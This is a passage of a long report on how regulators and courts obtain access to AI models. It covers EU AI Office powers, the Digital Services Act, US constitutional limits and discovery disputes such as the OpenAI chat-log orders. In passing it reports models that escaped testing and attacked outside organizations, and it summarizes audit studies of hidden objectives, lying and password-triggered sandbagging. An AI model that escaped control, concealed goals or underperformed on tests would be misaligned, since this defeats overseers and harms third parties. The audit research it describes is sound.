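The most unusual provision lets the Commission require a provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, but only to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the examiner's prompts would learn what the examiner suspected, and could prepare answers or train the model to pass the same tests. However, a developer without its own record may find it harder to contest the results later, which makes the examiner's records more important.

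#### Who does the evaluating

The Commission normally finds outside experts through an open call, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. To judge independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources; earlier work for the Commission; and any contracts over at least the previous 12 months with any provider, including the one under evaluation. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security.

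The Commission weighs a recent contract when considering an expert, but the contract does not automatically disqualify them. This is probably unavoidable, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that build them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin. The provider may object to an expert, but an objection can end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

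#### The file and the fines

If the Commission thinks a provider broke the rules, it can open proceedings that may end in a fine. It sends preliminary findings, and the provider gets at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes.

The provider can then ask to see the evidence. Its own staff receive the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. Normally only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance can see the whole file unredacted, except for the Commission's internal documents. They have to sign terms of disclosure, may use the material only for these or related proceedings, and may have to read it at the Commission's offices. They have to tell the Commission if they take a job with the provider or a competitor within three years after the investigation ends. This is similar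 to an attorneys'-eyes-only order in American litigation.

These rules protect the accused company's right to defend itself. The regulation does not open the file to researchers, journalists or people the model has harmed. Someone suing under the Product Liability Directive would still have to ask a court for evidence, even if the Commission had already tested the same model.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act, which sets the fines, applies the same maximum to companies that ignore information requests or refuse access, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1 percent for them. A lower maximum would make refusing access the cheaper choice for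 a company that expected an evaluation to go badly.

The Commission can also act before it opens proceedings. In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market based on an initial finding that the provider broke the law. For a developer about to release a major model, that could well be a bigger threat than a fine.

### What the AI Office has done with these powers

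The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received requests. The subjects included cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

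The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Like OpenAI's agents, an Anthropic model had escaped testing over the summer and attacked three outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

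The Commission does not appear to have used its evaluation power yet. In early December a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission's public statements have been tougher than its actions so far. In September another spokesperson pointed out that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

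Four months is not long for a new regulator, and the Act is designed to start with questions. But there are at least two reasons to doubt that model access will follow quickly, and the first is legal. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers cited by Constantin say the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest access power would not cover some of the most dangerous systems until their developers put them on the market.

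The other reason is staffing. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, puts the number working on AI safety at 40. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 people working on general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can write a decision fairly quickly to order employee-level access, but it needs people who know how to use it. In November, Pour Demain and other groups urged the EU in an open letter, summarized by Uuk, to move on from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

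Outsiders can prompt the AI Office to act. It has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers at AI companies and for businesses that build on other companies' models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). None of these channels gives the person who complains access to the model.

### Access for researchers under the Digital Services Act

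Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), does let outside researchers apply for companies' internal data. Under Article 40, they can request it to study systemic risks in the EU, or how well a company is reducing them. This applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large.

A researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The researcher must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, be able to keep the data secure and promise to publish the results free of charge. The request must be necessary for the research and proportionate to it. If the application is approved by the coordinator in the country where the company is based, that coordinator sends the company a reasoned request. The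 company must fulfill it, but has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. A company that asks for changes must propose another way to meet the request.

This design has some advantages over the AI Act's. The researcher chooses the question, so the regulator does not have to identify the problem itself. The duty to publish lets one investigation help the next, as the findings about New York's DNA software helped Corey Pickett. A company that objects has to offer an alternative, which American discovery rules do not generally require.

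But Article 40 gives access to data. A researcher might obtain records of what a recommendation system showed to users, but the article does not clearly provide for testing the model or inspecting its weights. Access also depends on the Commission designating the service. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, far above the threshold for designation, but a model that a company offers only to businesses could be very influential and still never qualify.

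The system for vetted researchers opened only in October 2025, so the longer record comes from a simpler part of Article 40, which covers data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three DSA violations, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. If a large platform resisted sharing even public data, researchers should probably expect strong resistance to requests for internal records.

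### Constitutional limits in the United States

An American version of the EU's powers would face constitutional challenges, whether Congress or a state enacted it. Developers would most likely argue that the government must let them object before they comply, may not compel them to speak, and may not take their trade secrets without paying.

The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as people. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand and made refusal a crime, because it gave hotels no chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker first. A law that let inspectors demand a developer's weights on the spot, and punished any delay, would probably fail for the same reason.

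The government can answer this by sending a subpoena. The Supreme Court said in *Patel* that a subpoena would be enough, because the recipient can contest it before complying. The judge would then normally apply the lenient *Morton Salt* standard. Sweeping, permanent demands are harder to defend. In January 2019, a federal judge blocked a New York City rule requiring Airbnb and similar companies to hand over monthly data about nearly all their hosts, finding that it likely violated the Fourth Amendment. An order to examine one model for a stated reason would be much easier to defend than a rule giving an agency continuous access to everything.

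Courts allow warrantless inspections in a few industries with a long history of close regulation, such as firearms and mining. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court refused to add hotels to that group. AI developers are unlikely to qualify soon, because most have faced specific regulation for only a few years.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated it by requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court objected to a law that made online businesses write assessments of how their products might harm children. An AI developer could argue that a compelled risk report similarly forces it to take a position on a controversial subject.

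Against this objection, the government has a stronger case for ordering access than for requiring reports. An order to let an examiner run tests does not require the company to say anything, and an order to hand over existing records does not require it to write opinions for the state. Courts also give the government more room to require factual, uncontroversial statements about a company's products. Even a company whose outputs count as protected speech cannot avoid discovery on that basis alone. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the Supreme Court let a libel plaintiff question journalists about their editorial decisions. These cases suggest that a test of a model's weights might be easier to defend than a required report on its risks, which seems a little odd.

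The property objection comes from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to sell its pesticides, and the agency planned to use some of the data to evaluate competitors' products and disclose some to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay if it destroys their value by revealing them. Model weights and training methods would very likely qualify if the developer had kept them secret.

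But Monsanto lost on most of its data. The Court found a possible taking only for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality. After 1978 the company knew the agency might disclose its data and chose to submit it in exchange for permission to sell. The government could therefore announce the access rules in advance and make them a condition of selling a model. It could also point out that a confidential examination reveals nothing to competitors, so the secret keeps its value. Where a taking does occur, the usual remedy is compensation, so a developer could not normally use a takings claim to stop the examination.

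The condition-of-sale argument has weakened since then. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for a share of the crop, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists, which it could publish. Whether the argument works for frontier models would therefore depend largely on whether judges see them as more like pesticides or more like raisins. The government can mostly avoid that question by keeping what its examiners learn confidential, but the public and later litigants would then learn less.

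## Deciding what to ask for: how much access answers which question

A court or regulator that can order access still has to decide what to order. Under Rule 34, a request must describe each item or category with "reasonable particularity", so a party that asks only for "the model" will probably meet an objection. It is usually better to start from the fact to be proved and work back to the evidence that could prove it.

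### From a suspicion to a request

Suppose a rejected job applicant suspects that a screening tool marks down older people. He needs to prove that the tool scores older applicants lower than similar younger ones. His evidence could include the scores of past applicants, new tests in which only the age changes, and the developer's own bias tests. He then has to work out who holds each of these and which ones he could use.

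The seven resources that Cen and colleagues identify make a good checklist for this step:

- The model lets an examiner test the system directly on chosen inputs.
- Data covers the material for training, fine-tuning and benchmarks. A party might get a full copy, or only the ability to search it for exact or approximate matches.
- Documentation records design decisions, which are hard to infer from anything else. Companies guard it closely for the same reason.
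- Logs show how the system behaved with real users.
- Expertise lets a party interpret the other items, and also write a precise request in the first place.
- Compute limits which analyses a party can run.
- Infrastructure is the tooling for running tests and analyzing the results. Outsiders can sometimes manage without the developer's tools, but more slowly.

For a hiring claim, Cen and colleagues suggest that the minimum might be query access, information about how the employer uses the tool (such as the prompt it supplies), and possibly a sample of applications. They do not include weights or training data. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, explains that training data would not settle the question because the same dataset can produce a system that discriminates and one that does not. A description of the training procedure has the same weakness and reveals more trade secrets.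 Training data and procedures are better evidence of whether the developer was careful. To learn how the finished system behaves, an examiner has to test it, much as a safety engineer can crash-test a car without taking it apart.

The applicant could therefore ask to submit 2,000 pairs of applications to the version of the system the employer used last spring, with the employer's settings, and to receive every score. The two applications in each pair would be identical except for signs of age. A judge can estimate the cost of this request, and the developer would find it hard to call the request a fishing expedition.

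The customer, rather than the developer, may have some of the evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a middle level of access consisting of logs, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and records of the tools an agent used. A company that deploys someone else's model typically has these, so a job applicant suing an employer may be able to get them without subpoenaing the developer, though the Workday plaintiffs found that this does not always work.

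### When one kind of access can replace another

Cen and colleagues argue that most forms of access are "functionally exchangeable", meaning that a party refused one form can often prove the same fact with another. Limited access to a model might be enough if the party also has fuller documentation and enough computing power to test the model systematically. A developer may also be willing to offer a form of access that is less convenient for the other side if it reveals fewer secrets.

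In one example, a model has reproduced a publisher's paywalled articles, and the developer replies that the model was only predicting the kind of thing journalists write. The publisher could test this by querying models of similar size, some released before an article appeared and some after. If only the later models can reproduce it, ordinary prediction is a poor explanation. The developer might say it has retired the older models and offer a search of its training data instead.

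This swap works because finding the article in the data shows that the model could have copied it. Finding nothing proves much less, because a search by web address or exact wording can miss an article that another site republished or paraphrased.

In *Chubbs*, one of the DNA cases, the court accepted published descriptions of TrueAllele's method as a substitute for its source code. The substitute was inadequate because many different programs can fit the same description and, as New York's FST showed, a description may not reveal an error in the code.

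A judge could test any proposed substitute by asking whether it would look different if the suspicion were true. Cen and colleagues suggest that design documents or internal test results could sometimes replace source code, but they pass this test only if the suspected flaw would show up in them. If the suspected flaw is a coding error, supervised testing, which they also list, is a much better substitute.

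### Measuring the trade-off

Cen and colleagues based their argument about swaps on court cases. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how far it holds by building simulated auditors and varying how deep into a model they could see, how many queries they could make, and how much computing capacity they had.

Each simulated auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. At the lowest access level, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added the scores or probabilities behind that output. Higher levels added hidden layers, which hold the model's intermediate calculations, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers measured computing capacity by the number of parameters in the probe. They trained probes 64 times for every combination of the three resources and scored them on cases they had not been trained on. Where two combinations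 scored equally well, an auditor could trade one resource for another.

#### Estimating a fairness gap

The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and allowed between 4 and 100 queries per estimate.

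More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the model's yes-or-no predictions were enough for a fairly accurate estimate. More queries should help, because the gap is an average of outputs. A strict cap on queries, which a developer might request to stop anyone from copying its model, could therefore hurt a discrimination case more than a refusal to show the internals.

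#### Detecting manipulated answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose inputs on which the model reached the opposite decision with similar confidence, so the false answers looked plausible. They trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task.

A probe that saw only the final decisions did no better than chance, however many queries it made, but deeper access improved its results. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, seeing the raw score behind the decision added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, and the first hidden layer another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Making more than about 100 queries per model helped little. Examiners who run the model on their own machines have less need for such a detector, because the developer cannot swap the answers.

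#### Detecting lies

The third task used four existing language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. A hidden instruction told the model either to deceive the user or to answer truthfully, and the questions were simple, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. The probes had to separate the lies from the honest replies in the transcripts.

The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, on the same scale, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer and 100 transcripts, the probes scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, they scored 0.90, so thirty times as much data nearly made up for the missing layer. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, they scored 0.98. From the reply text alone, the probes scored 0.78 on Mistral but 0.91 on Gemma, so an access rule based on one model might be wrong for another.

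The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. Even with full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, where models gave wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions, the probes for Llama and Mistral were no better than guessing. More training transcripts often made this worse, probably because the probes learned the quirks of the lies in those transcripts. A party that wins access to a model's activations to build a lie detector could end up with one that detects only the kinds of lies it was trained on.

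#### How far the results carry

These figures support asking for more queries in a discrimination case and for internals when the developer may be faking its answers, but they are not good enough to turn into rules. In two of the three tasks, the models were tiny classifiers with five inputs and synthetic training data, very different from a commercial hiring tool. The researchers also knew the right answers in advance and used them to train the probes, whereas a real examiner usually has no list of which replies were lies. Other audit methods might do better with the same resources.

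"Computing capacity" also has a narrow meaning here. The largest probe had 200,000 parameters, so the finding that capacity mattered little in two of the tasks has no bearing on the hardware an examiner needs to run a frontier model. Goyal and colleagues tested access only as far as hidden layers. They did not test fine-tuning or access to weights, training data or documents, which cause many disputes over access.

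### The earlier case for deeper access

Two years earlier, Casper and colleagues had argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their main reason is that queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

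They illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An examiner with black-box access could compare the answers a model gives to conservatives and liberals, but only for the prompts the examiner thought of. If an examiner with white-box access found nothing in the model's activations that distinguished the two groups, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to a user's politics.

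This conflicts with the fairness result less than it seems. A sample of outputs estimates an average well but can easily miss rare failures, which were Casper and colleagues' main concern.

Examiners may not be able to use deeper access well, which is a bigger problem for the 2024 position. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model and got ten guesses at its hidden behavior. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary chat and 58 percent using its best black-box tool, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts. None of the tools that read or altered the models' internals did as well, and one meant to make the models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent.

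The black-box tools in that study let the agent do more than chat with the model. It could also write the first words of the model's reply or have the model continue plain text outside any conversation. A request for "API access" should list such functions, because a commercial interface may not offer them. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends adjustable settings, such as how much reasoning the model does, even for basic access. The investigating agent in the study was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might have learned more from the target model's internals. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise with the opposite result, in which a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective and a team with only API access did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, it is unclear how much the weights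 contributed.

The case for deeper access is stronger when the question is what a model can do. Charnock and colleagues point out that black-box results depend on the evaluator's prompting techniques, so a low score may only reflect poor prompting. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of which underperformed on tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify which models did this. Using prompts, transcripts and readings of the models' internals, it classified one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

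Detection was poor, but training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every underperforming model. Fine-tuning access can therefore reveal what a model can do even when nobody can show that it was hiding anything. The researchers caution that a skill may be easier to recover from artificial models like these than from one that conceals it for its own reasons.

### Matching the request to the question

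Whether a model has copied text is the one common question that outsiders have already answered on commercial models with queries alone. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four such models. After getting around one model's safeguards, they recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. They recovered 4 percent from another model, and most of their attempts on other books recovered 10 percent or less. Recovering a book's text is strong evidence of copying, but a failed attempt does not rule it out. By late November 2025, the model that had reproduced the most text was no longer available in its developer's chat interface, so a request should name the version and ask the developer to keep it.

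The table gives the lowest level of access likely to answer each question, and a next step where that may not be enough. The court decides separately whether the need justifies the burden.

| Question | Least intrusive access likely to answer it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system discriminate between groups? | Many queries to the deployed version, with the customer's settings; outputs only | Evidence for small classifiers (Goyal and colleagues); judgment for commercial tools |
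| Can the model reproduce a protected text? | Queries to a named version | Evidence that this can succeed (Ahmed and colleagues), but a failed attempt settles little |
| Was the text in the training data? | A search of the data by wording and web address, without a copy | Judgment, based on the approach in the *New York Times* case |
| Does the model have a dangerous capability? | Queries first; if they find nothing, fine-tuning on the developer's machines | Evidence from a few artificial models (Taylor and colleagues); judgment for real ones |
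| Does the model have a concealed objective? | Queries with control over how the reply begins; if they find nothing, training data and internals | Mixed evidence (Sheshadri and colleagues, and the earlier exercise); judgment on the order |

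## Weighing burden against need: the proportionality test

A judge can refuse a relevant and precise request if answering it would be too burdensome for what it would prove. For an AI developer, the burden may include engineering time, computing, loss of user privacy and the risk of losing trade secrets. Both sides usually have to argue about this burden before anyone knows what the evidence contains.

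### The six factors

Rule 26(b)(1), which EDRM's *Rule 26* sets out as amended in 2015, gives judges six things to consider:

- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount in controversy
- the parties' relative access to relevant information
- the parties' resources
- the importance of the discovery in resolving the issues
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit

The rule assigns no weights to the factors. Most of them predate the 2015 amendment. Allman (2020), a former general counsel, explains that they previously sat in a separate provision, Rule 26(b)(2)(C), which governed when courts should limit discovery. The amendment moved them into the definition of what a party may request. It also put the amount in controversy second on the list and added the factor on relative access. The rulemakers also removed a well-known phrase about information "reasonably calculated"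 to lead to admissible evidence, because many lawyers had treated it as the definition of relevance.

Relative access is probably the most useful factor for someone suing an AI developer, because the developer tends to have nearly all the evidence. The committee that drafted the amendment wrote in its note that the party with more information will often carry the heavier burden of responding, "and properly so". It also warned that a company cannot refuse a request just by calling it disproportionate. The company is expected to explain what complying would cost, which it knows best, and the requesting party is expected to explain why the evidence matters.

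### Zubulake: restore five tapes first

The best-known method for settling such a dispute comes from *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a New York case handled by Judge Shira Scheindlin. Laura Zubulake, an equities saleswoman, sued the bank for sex discrimination and retaliation. UBS gave her about 100 pages of emails, but she had kept about 450 pages, so UBS clearly hadn't produced them all. Many of the missing emails survived only on backup tapes, which UBS would have to restore before it could search them. It estimated the cost at $175,000, not counting its lawyers' time.

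Nobody could judge the tapes' value as evidence without restoring them, so in May 2003 Scheindlin ordered UBS to restore five tapes of Zubulake's choice at its own expense. This cost about $19,000, including legal review, and turned up roughly 600 relevant messages, none of which was direct evidence of discrimination. The sample also gave a better estimate than UBS's earlier guess of the cost of processing the other 77 tapes. Restoring and searching them would cost about $166,000, and having lawyers review the results would cost another $108,000.

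Scheindlin then applied seven factors of her own, giving the most weight to how well the request targeted relevant information and whether Zubulake could get it elsewhere. As Cen and colleagues note, the court allowed the restoration but made Zubulake, the requesting party, pay part of the cost. She paid 25 percent of the restoration and search costs, or about $41,000, and UBS paid for everything else. A jury awarded her about $29 million in 2005.

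Scheindlin considered cost-sharing only because the tapes were hard to access. UBS would have had to pay the full cost of searching its ordinary files. This distinction is a bit awkward for AI, because a developer chooses how to store its records and could ask its opponents to share the cost of searching records it had stored inconveniently.

### Twenty million conversations

OpenAI's chat logs resemble the backup tapes in some ways. The company compresses the logs for long-term storage and must decompress them before anyone can search their text.

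According to OpenAI's (2025) objection to the production order, the newspapers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. OpenAI offered 20 million. In July the newspapers asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI estimated that retrieving and decompressing 20 million conversations and removing details that identify users would take about 12 weeks, compared with 36 for 120 million. The National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called 20 million "surely more than enough". The newspapers accepted the smaller sample but kept the right to ask for more.

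The two sides then disagreed about what their agreement required. In October the newspapers demanded the whole sample, while OpenAI said it had offered the sample only as a pool to search. OpenAI proposed to look in it for the newspapers' text and hand over the matches. For the rest, it would run classifiers (programs that sort conversations by type) and share the statistics. The newspapers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of conversations would be relevant to their works, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI argued that the newspapers did not need to read the others.

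#### Judge Wang's reasons

Wang's *Order* of November 7 required OpenAI to produce everything, whether or not it had previously agreed to. On December 3, she explained more fully why she considered the conversations relevant. Those that reproduce articles bear on the newspapers' claims, and the rest bear on OpenAI's fair use defense, which depends partly on whether ChatGPT harms the market for the originals. If OpenAI wants to argue that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things, the newspapers need a way to check that.

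There is also a practical argument for handing over the full sample. Data Privacy and Security Insider points out that when one party controls the search tools, the other cannot confirm that the results are complete or test a different theory.

Wang treated users' privacy as part of the burden. She called their interests sincere but considered the burden minimal, because the sample was a tiny fraction of the logs, OpenAI was de-identifying it, and a protective order restricted its use. OpenAI had reasonable answers to the first two points. Leaving out billions of other conversations does not protect a user whose conversation is in the sample. De-identification removes names and contact details but can leave in a medical history or a trading strategy. OpenAI added that the *Times* had so far avoided producing its own employees' chat logs by making a similar privacy argument.

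#### Judge Stein's affirmance

OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, relying mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010). In that case a federal appeals court overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations before anyone had separated out the relevant ones. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, Stein found the case different because the wiretaps were secret and possibly illegal, whereas ChatGPT's users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI, and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them.

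Stein also rejected the argument that Wang had to choose the least burdensome option. OpenAI had cited a part of Rule 26 that requires courts to limit discovery when a party can get the evidence from a less burdensome "source". But OpenAI was offering a different method of searching the same source, so the provision did not fit its proposal well.

Stein reviewed Wang's rulings deferentially and found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Another judge could probably have accepted OpenAI's search proposal and also been upheld on appeal.

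#### Another 88 million

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. They dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The order, quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, describes "reservoirs" of 78 million and 10 million logs and requires the parties to agree on how to protect users' privacy. It brought the total, including the original sample, to 108 million logs, close to the 120 million OpenAI had resisted producing.

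In their July 2026 sanctions motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI's original estimates were false, and that it already held the 78 million conversations in de-identified form while telling the court how hard it would be to prepare 20 million. OpenAI responds that the reservoirs are not a new source because they came from the same body of conversations as the sample. That doesn't answer the complaint about burden. If the allegation is true, the court weighed the burden of work that OpenAI had already largely done on a different set of logs.

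A judge should therefore ask the developer for an estimate of hours and dollars, and also require it to state under oath which search tools it has, which datasets it has already processed and what it has used them for. Without that information, neither the judge nor the requesting party can tell whether a cheaper option exists.

OpenAI has since used the sample in its own defense. In an October 2026 brief summarized in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), it said its expert had found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations. This seems to support Wang's ruling on relevance, because OpenAI needs the conversations without copying to show that 24 is a small number. The newspapers can use the figure too, since 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 copies at the same rate. They dispute that the sample is representative, partly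 because OpenAI deleted some of the selected logs and substituted others. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties have asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial.

### How much is enough? Concord and Kadrey

Wang had relied on *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers accuse Anthropic of copying song lyrics. The judge, Susan van Keulen, had already decided that a statistically significant sample of prompts and outputs would be proportional. She still had to set the sample's size, and did so in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025).

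Both sides expected about 0.006 percent of the records to be relevant and wanted 95 percent confidence in the result. They disagreed about the margin of error. Anthropic proposed 25 percent and the publishers 5 percent, in each case as a share of the figure being estimated. The standard formula for the number of records is:

n = z²(1 − p) / (e²p)

Here p is the expected share of relevant records, e is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Anthropic's margin gives a sample of about 1 million records, and the publishers' gives nearly 26 million. Van Keulen chose a margin of about 11.3 percent, which gives 5 million. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many records, so each further gain in precision requires a larger increase in the sample. The formula doesn't determine how much precision is enough, but the judge can use it to see how much precision the extra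 burden would add.

Van Keulen also considered how far she could trust the evidence about the sample. Anthropic's expert had cited a real article, but with a title and authors that Claude had invented while formatting the reference. She struck the paragraph containing the citation and said the mistake hurt the credibility of the whole declaration.

The same formula suggests that OpenAI's offer of 20 million conversations was fairly reasonable. If 0.001 percent of conversations were relevant, which is the lower of the newspapers' two estimates, a sample of 20 million would give a margin of about 14 percent, and 120 million would reduce it to just under 6 percent. But verbatim copies turned out to be much rarer. With only 24 of them, the margin is about 40 percent even if the sample is perfectly random, so 20 million conversations may be too few to estimate how common verbatim copies are.

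*Concord* is weaker support for producing a full sample over a developer's objection. OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic had volunteered to hand over its whole sample, so the court never had to weigh that disclosure against users' privacy.

*Kadrey v. Meta* shows how a judge might limit access to training data. Authors who accuse Meta of training its Llama models on their books sought the fine-tuning data and the raw material behind it. Meta denied that the fine-tuning data contained the books themselves, and an employee's testimony left the point unclear.

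In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 374* (2025), Judge Thomas Hixson granted the plaintiffs access to the data Meta had used to teach its models to avoid intellectual property violations. He reasoned that the plaintiffs could not prove what was in datasets they had never seen, and had to show only that looking would be worthwhile. This is a sensible standard, because otherwise they would need to see the data to justify their request to see it. He did not accept Meta's objection that any copies in the data would duplicate material it had already produced, because using those copies for a second kind of training could be a separate infringement.

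Hixson refused to order production of the raw data as disproportionate, because Meta's own research papers suggested it was massive and of "dubious value". According to one paper, Meta had set aside millions of outside examples and got better results with fewer, higher-quality ones. This part of the ruling is less convincing, because Meta was judging how well the data would train a chatbot, and data that is bad for training can still be good evidence of copying.

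### A ratio for judges

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test meant to make these decisions more consistent. It applies when a party needs evidence that its opponent controls.

The first step is to compare which of the seven resources, from models to infrastructure, each side has. The request fails if the requesting party can already prove its claim, or could not do so even with everything the producing party has.

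The second step sets a baseline: the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim. In a hiring case this might be the ability to query the screening tool with the employer's settings. The request passes if:

benefit of request / risk of request ≥ benefit of baseline / risk of baseline

Benefit is roughly what the requesting party would have to spend to create equivalent access for itself. Risk is the harm disclosure could do to the producing party, multiplied by its probability. A $10 million trade secret with a 1 percent chance of leaking would count as a $100,000 risk.

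In the third step, the producing party can offer an alternative, such as supervised testing or a search of its data. The alternative must be as useful for proving the point and must not have a worse ratio of burden to need. A company that would rather not open its systems could also accept an adverse inference, which would let the judge or jury assume that the missing evidence would have hurt its case.

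The test has some strengths. The baseline guarantees a plaintiff with a valid claim at least some access, and secrecy weighs against access but cannot rule it out on its own. Because the test uses a ratio, a judge does not have to convert privacy or secrecy into the same units as evidence, and can instead ask whether a request that triples the risk at least triples the benefit.

But the ratio can reject the better option. The figures below are invented for a hiring case.

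| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio | Benefit minus risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: queries only | $400,000 | $20,000 | 20 | $380,000 | Allowed |
| Queries and the developer's bias tests | $600,000 | $25,000 | 24 | $575,000 | Passes |
| Queries and past applicants' scores | $900,000 | $60,000 | 15 | $840,000 | Fails |

The request for applicants' scores has by far the largest net benefit, but it fails because its ratio of benefit to risk is below 20. An addition to the baseline passes only if its own ratio is at least as good as the baseline's. The scores add $500,000 of benefit for $40,000 of risk, which most people would consider a good trade, but that ratio is only 12.5.

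A very safe baseline makes the problem worse. Suppose the risk of queries falls from $20,000 to $5,000, which raises the baseline ratio to 80. The bias tests are as useful and as risky as before, but queries and tests together now have a ratio of 60, so they fail. With a public chatbot, querying carries almost no additional risk, so hardly anything else could pass. Taken literally, the proportionality test might have kept the ChatGPT logs out of the newspapers' case, although Cen and colleagues think de-identified logs could pass in a similar case.

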